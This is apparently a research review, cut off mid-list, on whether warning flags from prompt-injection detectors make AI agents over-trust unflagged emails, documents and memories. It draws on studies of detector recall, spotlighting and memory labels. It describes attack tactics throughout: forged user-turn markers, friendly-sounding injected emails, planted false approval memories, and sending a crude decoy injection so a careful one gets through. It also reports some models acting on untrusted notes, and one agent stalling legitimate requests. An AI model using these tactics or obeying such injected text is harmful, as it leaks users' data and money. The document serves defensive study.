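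Sometimes a label has no measurable effect even on the item that carries it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy messages, some of which were labeled as written by an AI or a human expert. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how accurate they judged the message to be or how far it shifted their views. An agent may likewise report correctly that an email is flagged without the flag having affected what it does.

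### When each effect is likely to win

Readers seem most likely to place extra trust in unlabeled items when labels are attached to particular items and readers can suppose that someone has checked the rest. They seem more likely to become generally suspicious when a warning comes before the items and doesn't say which of them are bad. It probably also matters whether readers trust the labeler, and whether they think a label means that an item is false or only that AI was used. These conclusions are fairly speculative because they come from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways.

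Clayton and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they assigned the general warning and the tags separately and at random. Some participants therefore got both. The coefficients in their regression imply the following changes for headlines without a tag, in points on the four-point scale, compared with people who saw no warnings of any kind:

| What participants saw | Untagged false headlines | True headlines |
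|---|---|---|
| "Disputed" tags | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| "Rated false" tags | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| General warning and "disputed" tags | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| General warning and "rated false" tags | −0.01 | +0.05 |

When people saw only the general warning, they were more doubtful of every headline. When some headlines also carried tags, that extra doubt about the untagged ones disappeared. Perhaps people focused their suspicion on the tagged headlines and relaxed about the rest.

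An agent can likewise receive both a standing instruction about third-party text and warnings on particular results. If agents responded as these participants did, a flag on email 2 could make an agent less likely to apply the standing instruction to email 4, even if flags did little harm without such an instruction. An experiment with flags but no standing instruction would not detect this effect.

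The evidence for this pattern is thin. Of the four interactions between the general warning and the tags, only the one for true headlines with "rated false" tags was statistically significant. Neither interaction was significant for untagged false headlines, which are the better parallel to email 4. The pattern may also have appeared because the general warning was wearing off. Participants read the warning once, at the start, and in the groups with tags the analysis left out headlines that came before the first tag, so the remaining ratings came later on average.

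## How much extra trust does a missing flag justify?

A missing flag justifies some extra trust, because a working detector flags at least some attacks. The amount depends mostly on the detector's recall, the share of real injections that it flags. Recall varies so much with the type of text and attack that an agent could easily misjudge the risk tenfold. Probability theory and detector tests together show how much an agent should trust unflagged text, but they don't measure how much agents actually trust it.

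### From a missing flag to a probability

Suppose 200 out of 10,000 emails (2%) contain an injection. A detector flags 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless emails. That leaves 20 malicious emails and 9,702 harmless ones without a flag, so an unflagged email has a 20 in 9,722, or 0.21%, chance of being malicious.

If the detector flags only 10% of the injections, 180 malicious emails go unflagged, and the chance that an unflagged email is malicious is 1.82%, only slightly below the 2% before the scan. An agent that assumes 90% recall when the real figure is 10% underestimates this risk by a factor of nearly nine.

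The general formula needs four quantities: the base rate p, which is the share of all items that are malicious; the share c of items that the detector scans; its recall r; and its false-positive rate f, the share of harmless items that it flags. A malicious item gets a flag if the detector both scans and recognizes it, so it has no flag with probability 1 − cr. A harmless item has no flag with probability 1 − cf. By Bayes' rule,

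P(malicious | no flag) = p(1 − cr) / [p(1 − cr) + (1 − p)(1 − cf)]

A missing flag multiplies the odds that an item is malicious by (1 − cr) / (1 − cf), where cr is the fraction of malicious items the detector flags and cf is the fraction of harmless items it flags. This factor is below 1 whenever cr is greater than cf, so a missing flag from any detector better than chance is evidence that the item is harmless, though often only weak evidence. An agent that lowers its estimate of those odds by this factor is responding correctly, and any further reduction is over-trust.

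A missing flag is much weaker evidence when the detector can't read many of the emails. If it can read only half of them, an unflagged email still has a 1.1% chance of being malicious, even with 90% recall on the emails it can read. If the agent knows that the detector couldn't read a particular email, like the scanned phone bill in email 5, the missing flag is no evidence and the chance stays at 2%.

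False positives matter much less here. If the detector with 90% recall wrongly flagged 30% of harmless emails instead of 1%, the chance that an unflagged email is harmful would rise only from 0.21% to 0.29%. The flags would become nearly useless, though, since about 94% would be false alarms.

The 2% base rate is only an example. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for typical injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. The true figure must be higher, because a phrase search misses unusual wording. Someone's inbox may also be a much more likely target than a random web page. Even at 8 per million, an agent that mistook 10% recall for 90% would understate the risk about ninefold, because the base rate hardly affects the size of this error.

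### What a wrong guess about recall costs

Suppose handling a harmless email gives the user 1 unit of benefit, obeying an injection does 100 units of harm, and the agent obeys any injection in an email it acts on. The agent should then act on an email only if the chance that it is malicious is below 1 in 101, or about 1%.

Without a detector, each email has a 2% chance of being an attack, and the agent should not act on any of the 10,000 emails. With 90% recall, it should act on the unflagged ones. It gains 9,702 units from harmless emails and loses 2,000 to the 20 attacks the detector missed, so the user ends up 7,702 units better off than with no detector. But if recall is really 10% and the agent still acts on every unflagged email, it loses 18,000 units to 180 missed attacks, and the user ends up 8,298 units worse off than with no detector.

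Even though the detector had 90% recall, the attack success rate rose from zero to 10%, because the agent had previously ignored every email. The user was still better off overall. So if q₁ (how often the agent obeys email 4 when email 2 has a warning) exceeds q₀ (how often it does so without the warning), this doesn't prove over-trust. We also need to compare the agent's behavior with the detector's actual recall.

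An agent usually doesn't know that recall. If it thinks 10% and 90% are equally likely, it should act as if recall were about 50%, which gives a 1.0% chance that an unflagged email is malicious. If its developer has wrongly told it that recall is 90%, the agent is reasoning correctly from bad information. The user suffers the same losses whether the error is in the agent's reasoning or in its information, but better reasoning would not correct the information.

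The warning on email 2 also affects how much the agent should trust email 4. The agent learns from it that a detector is running, which it may not have known, so the missing flag on email 4 becomes evidence that the email is safe. But the warning also suggests that someone is attacking this inbox, which raises the base rate. Suppose the base rate for the other emails rises from 2% to 10%. With 90% recall, the chance that email 4 is malicious is 1.1%, so the agent should trust it more than it did before seeing any flag. With 10% recall, the chance is 9.2%, so the agent should trust it much less.

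The more likely the flag on email 2 is to be right, the more the base rate should rise. In the first example, about 65% of flags mark real injections. If the same detector ran on web pages, where the base rate is 8 per million, fewer than one flag in a thousand would. An agent that became suspicious of a whole website after one such flag would nearly always be overreacting.

### The headline readers, by the same formula

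According to the formula, participants in the sharing study by Pennycook and colleagues had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. With p = 0.5, cr = 0.75 and f = 0, it gives a 20% chance that an unstamped headline was false, which matches the actual count of 4 in 20. The four unstamped fabrications benefited too, because a missing stamp is equally good evidence for every unstamped headline.

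Pennycook and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more general model. The reader starts with beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often they make mistakes. The model predicts that a warning lowers the reader's belief in a headline and a missing warning raises it, whatever that belief was to begin with. If fact-checkers also label the headlines they find to be true, an unlabeled headline must be one they never examined. True and false headlines then lack a label with the same probability, 1 − c, which cancels out of the formula and leaves the starting belief, p. The model therefore predicts no implied truth effect in the group that saw "TRUE" stamps.

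The cancellation assumes that false items are as likely to be examined as true ones. Attackers can undermine this assumption by choosing formats that a detector can't read. An unscanned image in an inbox might then be more likely than average to be malicious.

The same approach gives a rough idea of whether headline readers trusted too much. In the first study, half of the false headlines had a "disputed" tag, so a fully informed reader should have doubled the odds that an untagged headline was true. If we treat the accuracy ratings as probabilities, the average for untagged false headlines should have risen from 0.22 to about 0.36, but it rose only to 0.229. This suggests that participants reacted too little, if anything. However, nobody had told them how many headlines the fact-checkers had examined, and a rating of "somewhat accurate" isn't really a probability. In the AI-image study by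 Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels carried no information about truth, so any rise in belief was excess trust.

### The same detector can have 95% recall or 2%

How much more an agent should trust unflagged text depends on how well its detector works on the kind of text the agent reads. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on attacks from three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace, τ-bench simulates customer service, and BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless items in each benchmark. The table shows recall for four of the detectors, followed by the chance that an unflagged item would be malicious if 2% of all items were.

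| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% → 1.98% | 52.7% → 0.97% | 95.1% → 0.10% |
| Prismor | 72.2% → 0.57% | 15.2% → 1.72% | 4.0% → 1.94% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% → 0.63% | 57.9% → 0.86% | 10.4% → 1.81% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% → 0.37% | 100% → 0% | 37.7% → 1.27% |

A developer who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score and then used it on text like AgentDojo's would underestimate the risk in unflagged items by a factor of about 20.

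Liu traces this to training data. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and this didn't help. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions it had seen in training and 55.8% of the others. The detectors seem to be better at recognizing familiar kinds of document than at recognizing injections.

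Lowering the threshold at which a detector raises a flag would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tried every threshold for three detectors they trained. No threshold combined strong overall performance with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on harmless text about security topics. One detector also caught only 43.5% of attacks in text about code, although it was nearly perfect elsewhere.

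### Attacks in polite language

Some detectors look for harmful content more than for instructions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) hid harmless-sounding instructions, such as a request to translate the answer into another language, in documents. Three detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of these instructions. They also scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly safe, so showing the agent a detector's score as well as its flags wouldn't have helped much.

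One of the three, ProtectAI v2, did worse than chance on these documents. It flagged about 31% of the malicious ones and 40% of the harmless ones. With a base rate of 2%, an unflagged document had a 2.3% chance of being malicious, slightly higher than average, so a missing flag justified no extra trust.

The attacks that the detectors missed were about as effective as the ones they caught. Biswas tried the injections on two small open models that had no other defense. For the two larger detectors, 38% to 44% of the missed attacks worked, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught ones.

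The attack in email 4 poses as ordinary office business, and Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) report similar cases in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*. In a sample of errors by a classifier that predicted which attacks on an email assistant would succeed, 44% were missed attacks that imitated a normal exchange, often a meeting confirmation. The researchers also tested five publicly available detectors on synthetic attacks against agents. With thresholds strict enough to keep false alarms rare, the detectors caught none of the attacks. GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to judge each text, caught about 75%.

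Some detectors, called probes, read the agent's internal activity instead of the text alone. They need little extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation, and Anthropic runs them on tool results in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026). Kale and Vishwanath show that a high score on the usual test means little, because a classifier could do almost as well using only the position in the conversation and the length of the text. They trained a better probe on closely matched harmless examples. It flagged a median of 96% of attacks written as plain text in applications it had trained on, and 58% in new applications.

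### False statements with no instruction

A message can also mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. According to Email 1, a meeting has moved to three o'clock. If that is a lie, the agent will put the wrong time in its summary, even though the email contains no injection to detect.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted falsehoods in an agent's long-term memory, which stored facts from earlier conversations. For example, the user had 20 Spotify playlists, but one planted memory listed 15. A screening system that caught 83.2% of the indirect injections in a standard collection flagged none of 360 planted falsehoods. The falsehoods made up only 1.2% of the memory, but the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

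An agent that applied the 83.2% figure to false statements would underestimate the risk about sixfold. Even for injections, the figure is narrower than it seems, because a component that looked for passwords and other secrets caught 62% of the attacks on its own, while the rules written specifically for injections caught none.

Karunanidhi argues that a better detector of the same kind would not solve this, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. Schlichtkrull (2025) makes the same argument in *Attacks by Content* and suggests that agents check claims against other sources. One of his examples is a website that falsely promises to refund 90% of the price of an airline ticket. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket would have a good reason to buy there, even though the page contains no instruction to ignore its user.

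A missing flag from an injection detector is at most a reason to think that an email contains no planted instruction, not a reason to believe what the email says. An agent that believes an email's claims because it wasn't flagged is over-trusting the email, even if the detector never misses an injection.

### Attackers can choose to be unflagged

All these recall figures come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can rewrite an attack that fails. Some detectors are free to download, so the attacker may be able to test each version privately and send only one that passes.

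Suppose that half of the 200 malicious emails are crude and the other half have been adapted to get past the detector. The detector flags 90 of the 100 crude emails but only 10 of the 100 adapted ones. A benchmark of crude attacks would measure recall at 90%, but recall on these emails is 50%. The chance that an unflagged email is malicious is 1.0%, about five times what the benchmark implies. Of the 100 malicious emails the detector misses, 90 come from the attackers who put in the most effort.

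Tests with adaptive attackers support this concern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defenses, including PIGuard, did well against fixed attacks, but attack success rates reached up to 50% once attackers could observe the results and revise their attacks. The adaptive test used 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those for fixed attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defenses tested.

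An attack can escape detection even when the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its own safety rules. The attacker had optimized the prompts only to overcome the model's refusals. The prompts succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with one model and 94% with another, and the detector flagged none of them.

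Newer benchmarks try to measure adaptation. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), one program analyzes why an injection failed, another rewrites it, and the test restarts from the same point. But adaptation takes effort, and many attackers may not bother. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed on the web. Their search for known phrases was bound to favor repetitive attacks, but the result still suggests that a detector can stop many crude attacks, though the ones it misses may be more sophisticated.

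### When partial flagging does more harm than good

The calculation for AI-image labels in the previous section also works for attacks on agents, with attack success in place of belief and recall r in place of the share of fakes that carry a label. The warning effect W is now the fall in the attack success rate for an injection with a flag, and the implied truth effect I (earlier called S) is the rise for an injection without one. If the detector scans everything, flags increase the number of successful attacks when

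r < I / (W + I)

The break-even recall is about 26% for belief and 32% for sharing, based on the estimates from the two original headline studies. If the detector scans only part of the input, cr replaces r.

Suppose an injection against an agent succeeds 30% of the time when nothing is flagged, 5% when the injection is flagged, and 40% when only other items are flagged. Then W is 25 percentage points, I is 10, and the break-even recall is about 29%. With 70% recall, the overall success rate falls from 30% to 15.5%. With 10% recall, it rises to 36.5%.

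At a 1% false-positive rate, nine of the fifteen detectors in Liu's tests had recall below the 29% threshold on AgentDojo, as did seven on τ-bench and ten on BIPIA. The best detectors on the two agent benchmarks were far above it. But the 40% is invented, and we can't know the real threshold for any agent without measuring I.

The increase I is limited because an attack can't succeed more than 100% of the time. Schlichtkrull gave models misleading documents and asked whether to include them in a summary for the user. GPT-4.1 included 90% of them, but only 25% when a critical note about the source came with the document. W is therefore 65 points and I is at most 10, so the break-even recall could not be above about 13%. Partial flagging can do less harm to an agent that already falls for nearly every attack than to a cautious one, because the success rate of attacks on the cautious agent has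 further to rise.

I probably also depends on the detector's recall. An agent that knows its detector misses most attacks has little reason to give unflagged items extra trust, so its I should be small. Pennycook and colleagues make a similar point about readers who believe that fact-checkers examine very few headlines. The worst case is an agent that overestimates a weak detector.

### One success may be enough

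An average success rate can be misleading if the attacker needs to succeed only once. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for false alarms. If a detector scans a long document in 402 overlapping pieces and has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it will wrongly flag the document 98% of the time.

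In the illustration above, 70% recall cut the average success rate from 30% to 15.5%. But over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99.9% to 96.6%. Repeated attempts on the same agent are rarely independent, so these figures exaggerate how quickly the attacker's chances grow, but persistence clearly helps. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by a program that learned from its failures. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

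Flags can also help some attackers while lowering the average success rate. In the illustration, flags halve the average success rate across all attacks, but an attacker who can reliably evade the detector has a 40% chance of success per attempt, up from 30% with no flags. Over five attempts, that attacker's chance of at least one success rises from 83% to 92%.

Such an attacker could even trigger a flag on purpose, by sending a crude injection as email 2 and a careful one as email 4. A recall statistic would count catching email 2 as a success for the detector. But if the agent has an implied truth effect, the attacker loses nothing when email 2 is caught, and the flag makes email 4 more likely to work.

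## Do language models heed delimiters and warnings?

Some models do. In a recent test, several models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never acted on memories labeled as untrusted, while two other models acted on them most of the time. Labels that give a specific instruction have generally worked much better than marks that only show where a text came from.

If a model ignores the warning on email 2, it should treat email 4 the same with or without that warning, so the shares q₁ and q₀ would be equal. A model must therefore heed labels for the implied truth effect to occur, but heeding them isn't evidence of the effect. The experiments in this section compared labeled text with the same text without labels, or with text labeled as trusted. None measured how a model treats an unlabeled item beside a flagged one.

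### Spotlighting

The best-known way to mark untrusted text comes from Microsoft. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed a form of channel marking. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, explains the mark and forbids the model to obey any instructions in marked text. Spotlighting has three forms, shown here on a few words from email 4:

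- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text: <<Following up on the new hire>>
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words: Following^up^on^the^new^hire
- Encoding converts the text to a format such as base64, so that "Following up" becomes Rm9sbG93aW5nIHVw. The model has to decode it before it can do anything else.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiters, datamarking, and encoding on 1,000 documents, each containing a planted instruction to reply with only a particular keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents without a defense, more than half of the attacks worked. Telling the model not to follow instructions in the document made almost no difference. Adding delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Since the instruction did so little on its own, the marks themselves seem to have mattered.

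When text was encoded, GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes decoding it and did worse at ordinary language tasks. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting because the other two forms worked better, and noted that an attacker who learned the symbols could insert them too.

These results were encouraging, but the models are now old and the attack was easy to resist. Every planted instruction asked for the same odd behavior, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get around the marks.

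### Attacks that adapt to the marks

In Google's tests on Gemini, the results depended heavily on the attacker. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a conversation that contained a user's passport number. The user then asked about a meeting, and the model fetched a calendar entry that the attacker had shared with the user. The entry contained a planted instruction to copy the passport number into that same entry.

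Three programs searched for attack wordings that worked. TAP and Actor Critic generated ordinary sentences, while Beam Search added strings of random-looking tokens. The researchers first tested each defense against attacks developed on the undefended model, then had the programs develop new attacks with that defense in place.

One defense, a form of spotlighting, scattered special tokens through the calendar text. Another, called the Warning defense, ended the prompt, after the calendar text, with an instruction not to reveal the user's private information. The table shows the success rate of the best attack each program found.

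| Attack program | No defense | Spotlighting, fixed attacks | Spotlighting, adaptive attacks | Warning, fixed attacks | Warning, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 75.2% | 82.2% | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Spotlighting looked useful against two of the three programs until they could adapt to it. The final warning held up much better.

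Shi and colleagues think the final warning worked because of its position. When they explained prompt injection to the model, with examples, before it saw the calendar text, adaptive TAP attacks still succeeded 98.4% of the time. But the two instructions also differed in content. The final warning prohibited revealing private information, which was the one thing the attack required, and this close match may be why it worked so well. The researchers concede that the warning probably suits this simple test better than real use, since users sometimes want an assistant to share their private data with someone they trust.

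Google trained Gemini 2.5 on a large collection of attacks paired with good responses. To get those responses, the researchers ran the attacks with the final warning in the prompt and kept the answers in which the attack failed. The training was meant to make the model behave as if it had read the warning. It helped in most tests, but TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test. Adding the actual warning cut that rate to 6.2%, so a warning can still change a model's behavior greatly after such training.

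More recent results for spotlighting are worse. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested it against fixed attacks on two open models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. On AgentDojo, the simulated workplace benchmark, spotlighting changed the attack success rate from 39.5% to 43.9% for Gemma and from 11.7% to 11.4% for Nemotron. Across all eight comparisons in the study, it changed the rate by at most five percentage points.

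Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text helped Nemotron more, cutting the rate on AgentDojo from 11.7% to 6.3%. It helped Gemma little, and on one benchmark Gemma's rate rose slightly. Text placed after the data may be harder to overlook than marks within it, but repeating the request doesn't work everywhere.

It's hard to tell why spotlighting did so well in 2024 and so badly here. The models are different, and the newer attacks contain requests for plausible tool calls instead of a keyword. An agent also has to use information from tool results, so an instruction to ignore everything in them would often be wrong.

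*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorized message. Some levels used spotlighting, which added delimiters and replaced each space with a random string. Participants knew how the defense worked but not the exact delimiters.

The top teams often forged boundaries by inserting the special markers that open a user's turn, hoping that the model would read the rest of the email as a new request from the user. In a second phase, the organizers stripped such markers from the emails and combined delimiters with every other defense, but participants still found attacks that worked. One successful email was a friendly note from "Nate", who asked the reader to send an overdue confirmation and promised pizza and beer. Like email 4, it contained nothing that looks like an attack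 on a computer system.

### Why a mark is not a guarantee

Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that marking protects an agent only if the model heeds the mark. In his example, Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and writes the summary. The email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the account number and leads to the attacker's site.

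Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan but never obeys anything it reads. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn no more about Alice's data from it than from the reference agent. The reference agent sends the attacker nothing, so a web request containing the account number is a leak.

Now add marking. Let v be the email and m(v) the marked version, where m can be any marking that keeps different emails different. Let parse(v) be the instruction that a model would find in the plain email. Dongol assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses how the model interprets text, so the attacker can choose a model that first undoes the marking:

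parse(m⁻¹(m(v))) = parse(v)

This model finds the same instruction as before, and the agent leaks the account number whatever the marking looks like. If we instead assume the model finds no instructions in any marked text, the real agent behaves exactly like the reference agent and is secure. A proof-checking program verified both results.

The proof doesn't show whether, or how often, real models undo marks. But the worst case is plausible, because a model has to undo the marking to complete its task. It can't summarize a base64 email without decoding it, and once it has decoded the email, only its training and instructions keep it from following any commands inside. Dongol also cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks got past twelve defenses, including spotlighting.

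Whether a model heeds marks also matters for unmarked text. A model that responds to marked text exactly as it would to plain text can't infer anything from a missing mark, but one that treats them differently may.

### Labels on an agent's memories

The best recent evidence on which models heed labels comes from agents with long-term memory. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated an office assistant over 60 sessions. The assistant kept notes on twenty invented companies, such as which bank account to pay. Some details came from the user and others from outside documents. Attackers had planted false details or standing instructions in some of those documents, and the assistant might act on them many sessions later.

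In one condition, the notes had no labels. In another, the system labeled each note as trusted if it came from the user and untrusted if it came from a document, and showed the model these labels whenever it used its memory. The model could still act on untrusted notes. (The section on labeling designs covers a third condition, which enforced the labels outside the model.) Each model faced 150 planted items. The last column shows how often a model used an untrusted note to carry out a request, such as paying an invoice, when it had no trusted note to use.

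| Model | Attack success, no labels | Attack success, labels | Acted on an untrusted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 347 of 349 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 145 of 214 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 19 of 196 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0 of 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0 of 275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0 of 197 |

Three models treated the label as binding, and Luna nearly did. Terra acted on untrusted notes about two-thirds of the time, and Llama did so in 347 of 349 cases. The first two columns alone are therefore misleading about Llama. They show its attack success rate falling by 26 points, more than Gemini's, but most of that fall must have a cause other than the label. One likely cause is that untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions, so some planted notes had disappeared before the assistant needed them.

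Haiku's figures are weak evidence that labels work, because it saved only 6% of the planted items to begin with, leaving the labels almost nothing to prevent. It also acted on none of the 94 untrusted notes, which is better evidence.

Llama did use the labels in one situation. In all 990 cases where one of the six models had both a trusted and an untrusted note about the same detail and used one of them, it used the trusted one. Llama accounted for 182 of these cases. A model may therefore disregard a label when it has only one source, but still use the label to choose between two.

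That result may carry over to partial flagging, where flagged and unflagged items also appear side by side. If two emails give different bank details for the same supplier and only one has a warning, even a model like Llama might prefer the other. That would be a mistake if the detector had missed an attack in the unflagged email. But in Motwani's study, the preferred note was explicitly labeled "trusted" and really did come from the user. A model may not treat a missing label the same way. The study also doesn't show how often the models would have chosen the user's version without any labels.

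How much a label matters can also depend on the stakes. Sonnet never acted on an untrusted note when money or data would leave the system, but it used such notes in 74 of 156 requests that only called for a draft. Gemini used none in either case. If agents place extra trust in unlabeled text, a test with harmless tasks might give quite different results from a test with payments.

The careful models became less convenient to use because they heeded the labels. With no attacker present, Sonnet completed every request without involving the user when notes were unlabeled, but only 75% of requests when they were labeled. It stopped to ask about new bank details even when real suppliers had emailed them. It often asked about the same detail twice, because the system merged the user's answer with an untrusted note and labeled the result untrusted.

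Motwani used fixed attacks and a single prompt wording, so attack rates might not stay low against a determined attacker. She also summarizes other studies of labels on memories, and their results conflict. Zhan and colleagues tested seven models and found that unauthorized actions occurred about half the time before the models could see labels, but rarely afterward. Kwon, in a smaller study, found that a passive "unverified" tag gave little or unreliable protection.

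### What the label asks the model to do

One explanation for results like Kwon's is that a tag such as "unverified" doesn't specify what a model should do next. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested the content of labels more carefully, using a placebo. The label was attached to a tool, not an email. An attacker had installed the tool, which was supposed to report the computer's status but also read sensitive files and sent them to the attacker. The user then asked for an ordinary status check.

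Han put one of three labels in the tool's description. The first required the agent to read the tool's code before using it, and to avoid the tool if it couldn't read the code. The second only asked the agent to verify where the tool came from. The third was a placebo that had the same format and length as the first (107 Chinese characters) but didn't require the agent to check anything. Han ran each version 60 times in Claude Code, using three Chinese models: MiniMax-M3, deepseek-v4-pro and glm-5.3.

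| Label on the harmful tool | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Placebo of equal length | 96.7% |
| Check where the tool came from | 86.7% |
| Read the code first, and avoid the tool if you can't | 10.0% |

The placebo result shows that extra text alone did not make agents more careful. The label worked because it led agents to read the code, where the attack was visible. With the second label, agents looked only at the tool's description, which the attacker had written.

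Position mattered less than content. The full label held the rate to 13.3% in the system prompt, 10.0% in the tool's description and 1.7% in the user's message. Han moved the same label around, whereas the Gemini comparison changed the content and the position together, so Han's result need not conflict with the emphasis that Shi and colleagues place on position. The user's message may well be the best place for the label, though with 60 runs for each position the size of the advantage is uncertain.

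Putting the full label on a harmless version of the status tool also reduced agents' use of it, from 92.8% of runs to 51.7%. The agents usually found the information another way, so the share of completed tasks fell only from 98.9% to 96.7%.

Other text could cancel most of the label's effect. In a larger experiment with three agent programs, Han planted a false memory that the user had already approved the tool and that no review was necessary. The label alone had cut use of the tool from 90.6% to 9.4%, but adding the false memory raised it to 61.7%. The rate with the false memory varied by model, from 16.7% for glm-5.3 to 78.3% for MiniMax-M3 and 90.0% for deepseek-v4-pro, which had never used the tool when it saw only the label. Adding a statement before the memory that past records were unverified and didn't count as permission lowered the overall rate to 4.4%.

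So a model that heeds labels in one context can ignore them in another. This matters for email 4, whose author claims that the reader's assistant has full authorization. An attacker can write in the email that someone has approved the request, instead of relying on the agent to interpret a missing warning as approval.

### Naming the speaker

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested labels on false claims rather than on instructions. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to choose between two software packages, and one package's description contained the false claim that the other had been abandoned. Without any defense, the agent chose the package with the false description every time.

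The researchers then presented each description as a quotation from the package's own publisher. The agent still chose the dishonest package in all 72 cases. It had read the attribution, because it sometimes repeated it in its answer, but then it reasoned as though the claim were true.

Next, they added one line saying that publishers write the descriptions and that nobody had checked the descriptions' claims about other packages. This cut the number to 51 of 72. The line was a form of channel marking because it applied to all the descriptions. It gave the agent a reason for doubt without singling out the false claim.

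A third version was closer to a suspicion flag. The researchers annotated the false claim with the speaker's identity, a statement that the claim was unverified, and an instruction forbidding the agent to base its choice on it. Only 3 of 72 attacks still worked. As in Han's experiment, the label with a specific instruction worked far better than the one that only identified a source, although here the label was also attached directly to the false claim.

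In at least one of the three failures, the agent heeded the annotation but took it for an official warning about the honest package, which was the subject of the false claim. Annotations on harmless descriptions could also mislead the agent, and in one case it refused both packages because of "potentially biased/unverified claims". A flag can therefore affect how a model treats unflagged items, and not only by making them look safer.

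### Which models and wordings leave room for an inference

The clearest candidates for an implied truth effect are Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which never acted on an untrusted note, and GPT-6 Luna, which rarely did. They evidently treat a label as information about what they may do, so they could also treat a missing label as information. Llama 4 Maverick is a poor candidate when it reads one item at a time, but a plausible one when it chooses between two. GPT-6.1 Terra falls in between.

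Whether Han's three models heed a label depends on its wording. All three largely heeded the label that required the agent to read the code, but the placebo had almost no effect on the group as a whole. Spotlighting had little effect on Gemma and Nemotron, so removing its marks from some items would probably change little for them, though a different warning might still affect them.

Each of Anthropic's warnings in auto mode is attached to a particular result and tells the model what to do, which are the features that worked best in these experiments. If Claude heeds these warnings as reliably as Sonnet heeded the labels on its notes, the effect could realistically appear in Claude Code.

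The final warning in the Gemini tests was also very effective, but it applied to the whole prompt, so no item stood out for lacking it. The tests therefore didn't measure whether models take a missing warning as approval. Experiments that remove markers from some items come closer to measuring this.

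## Do language models read a missing label as approval?

Some models do, at least when the unlabeled text claims to be authorized. In the closest experiment, several models approved risky actions about as often when a claim of authorization had no label as when a label confirmed it. But that experiment only changed the label on a single claim, and no published study appears to have put a warning on one email, retrieved document or answer and measured how a model treated an unchanged one beside it. The evidence is therefore indirect, and it supports several conflicting predictions about email 4.

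### One claim, four labels

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested monitors, which are language models that decide whether an agent may go ahead with an action. Each monitor saw a proposed action and a note passed along by another part of the system. The 40 risky actions would all have been legitimate with proper authorization. One gave a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, and another refunded a customer $480. The action stayed the same while Hu varied the note:

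- **No claim:** the note doesn't mention authorization.
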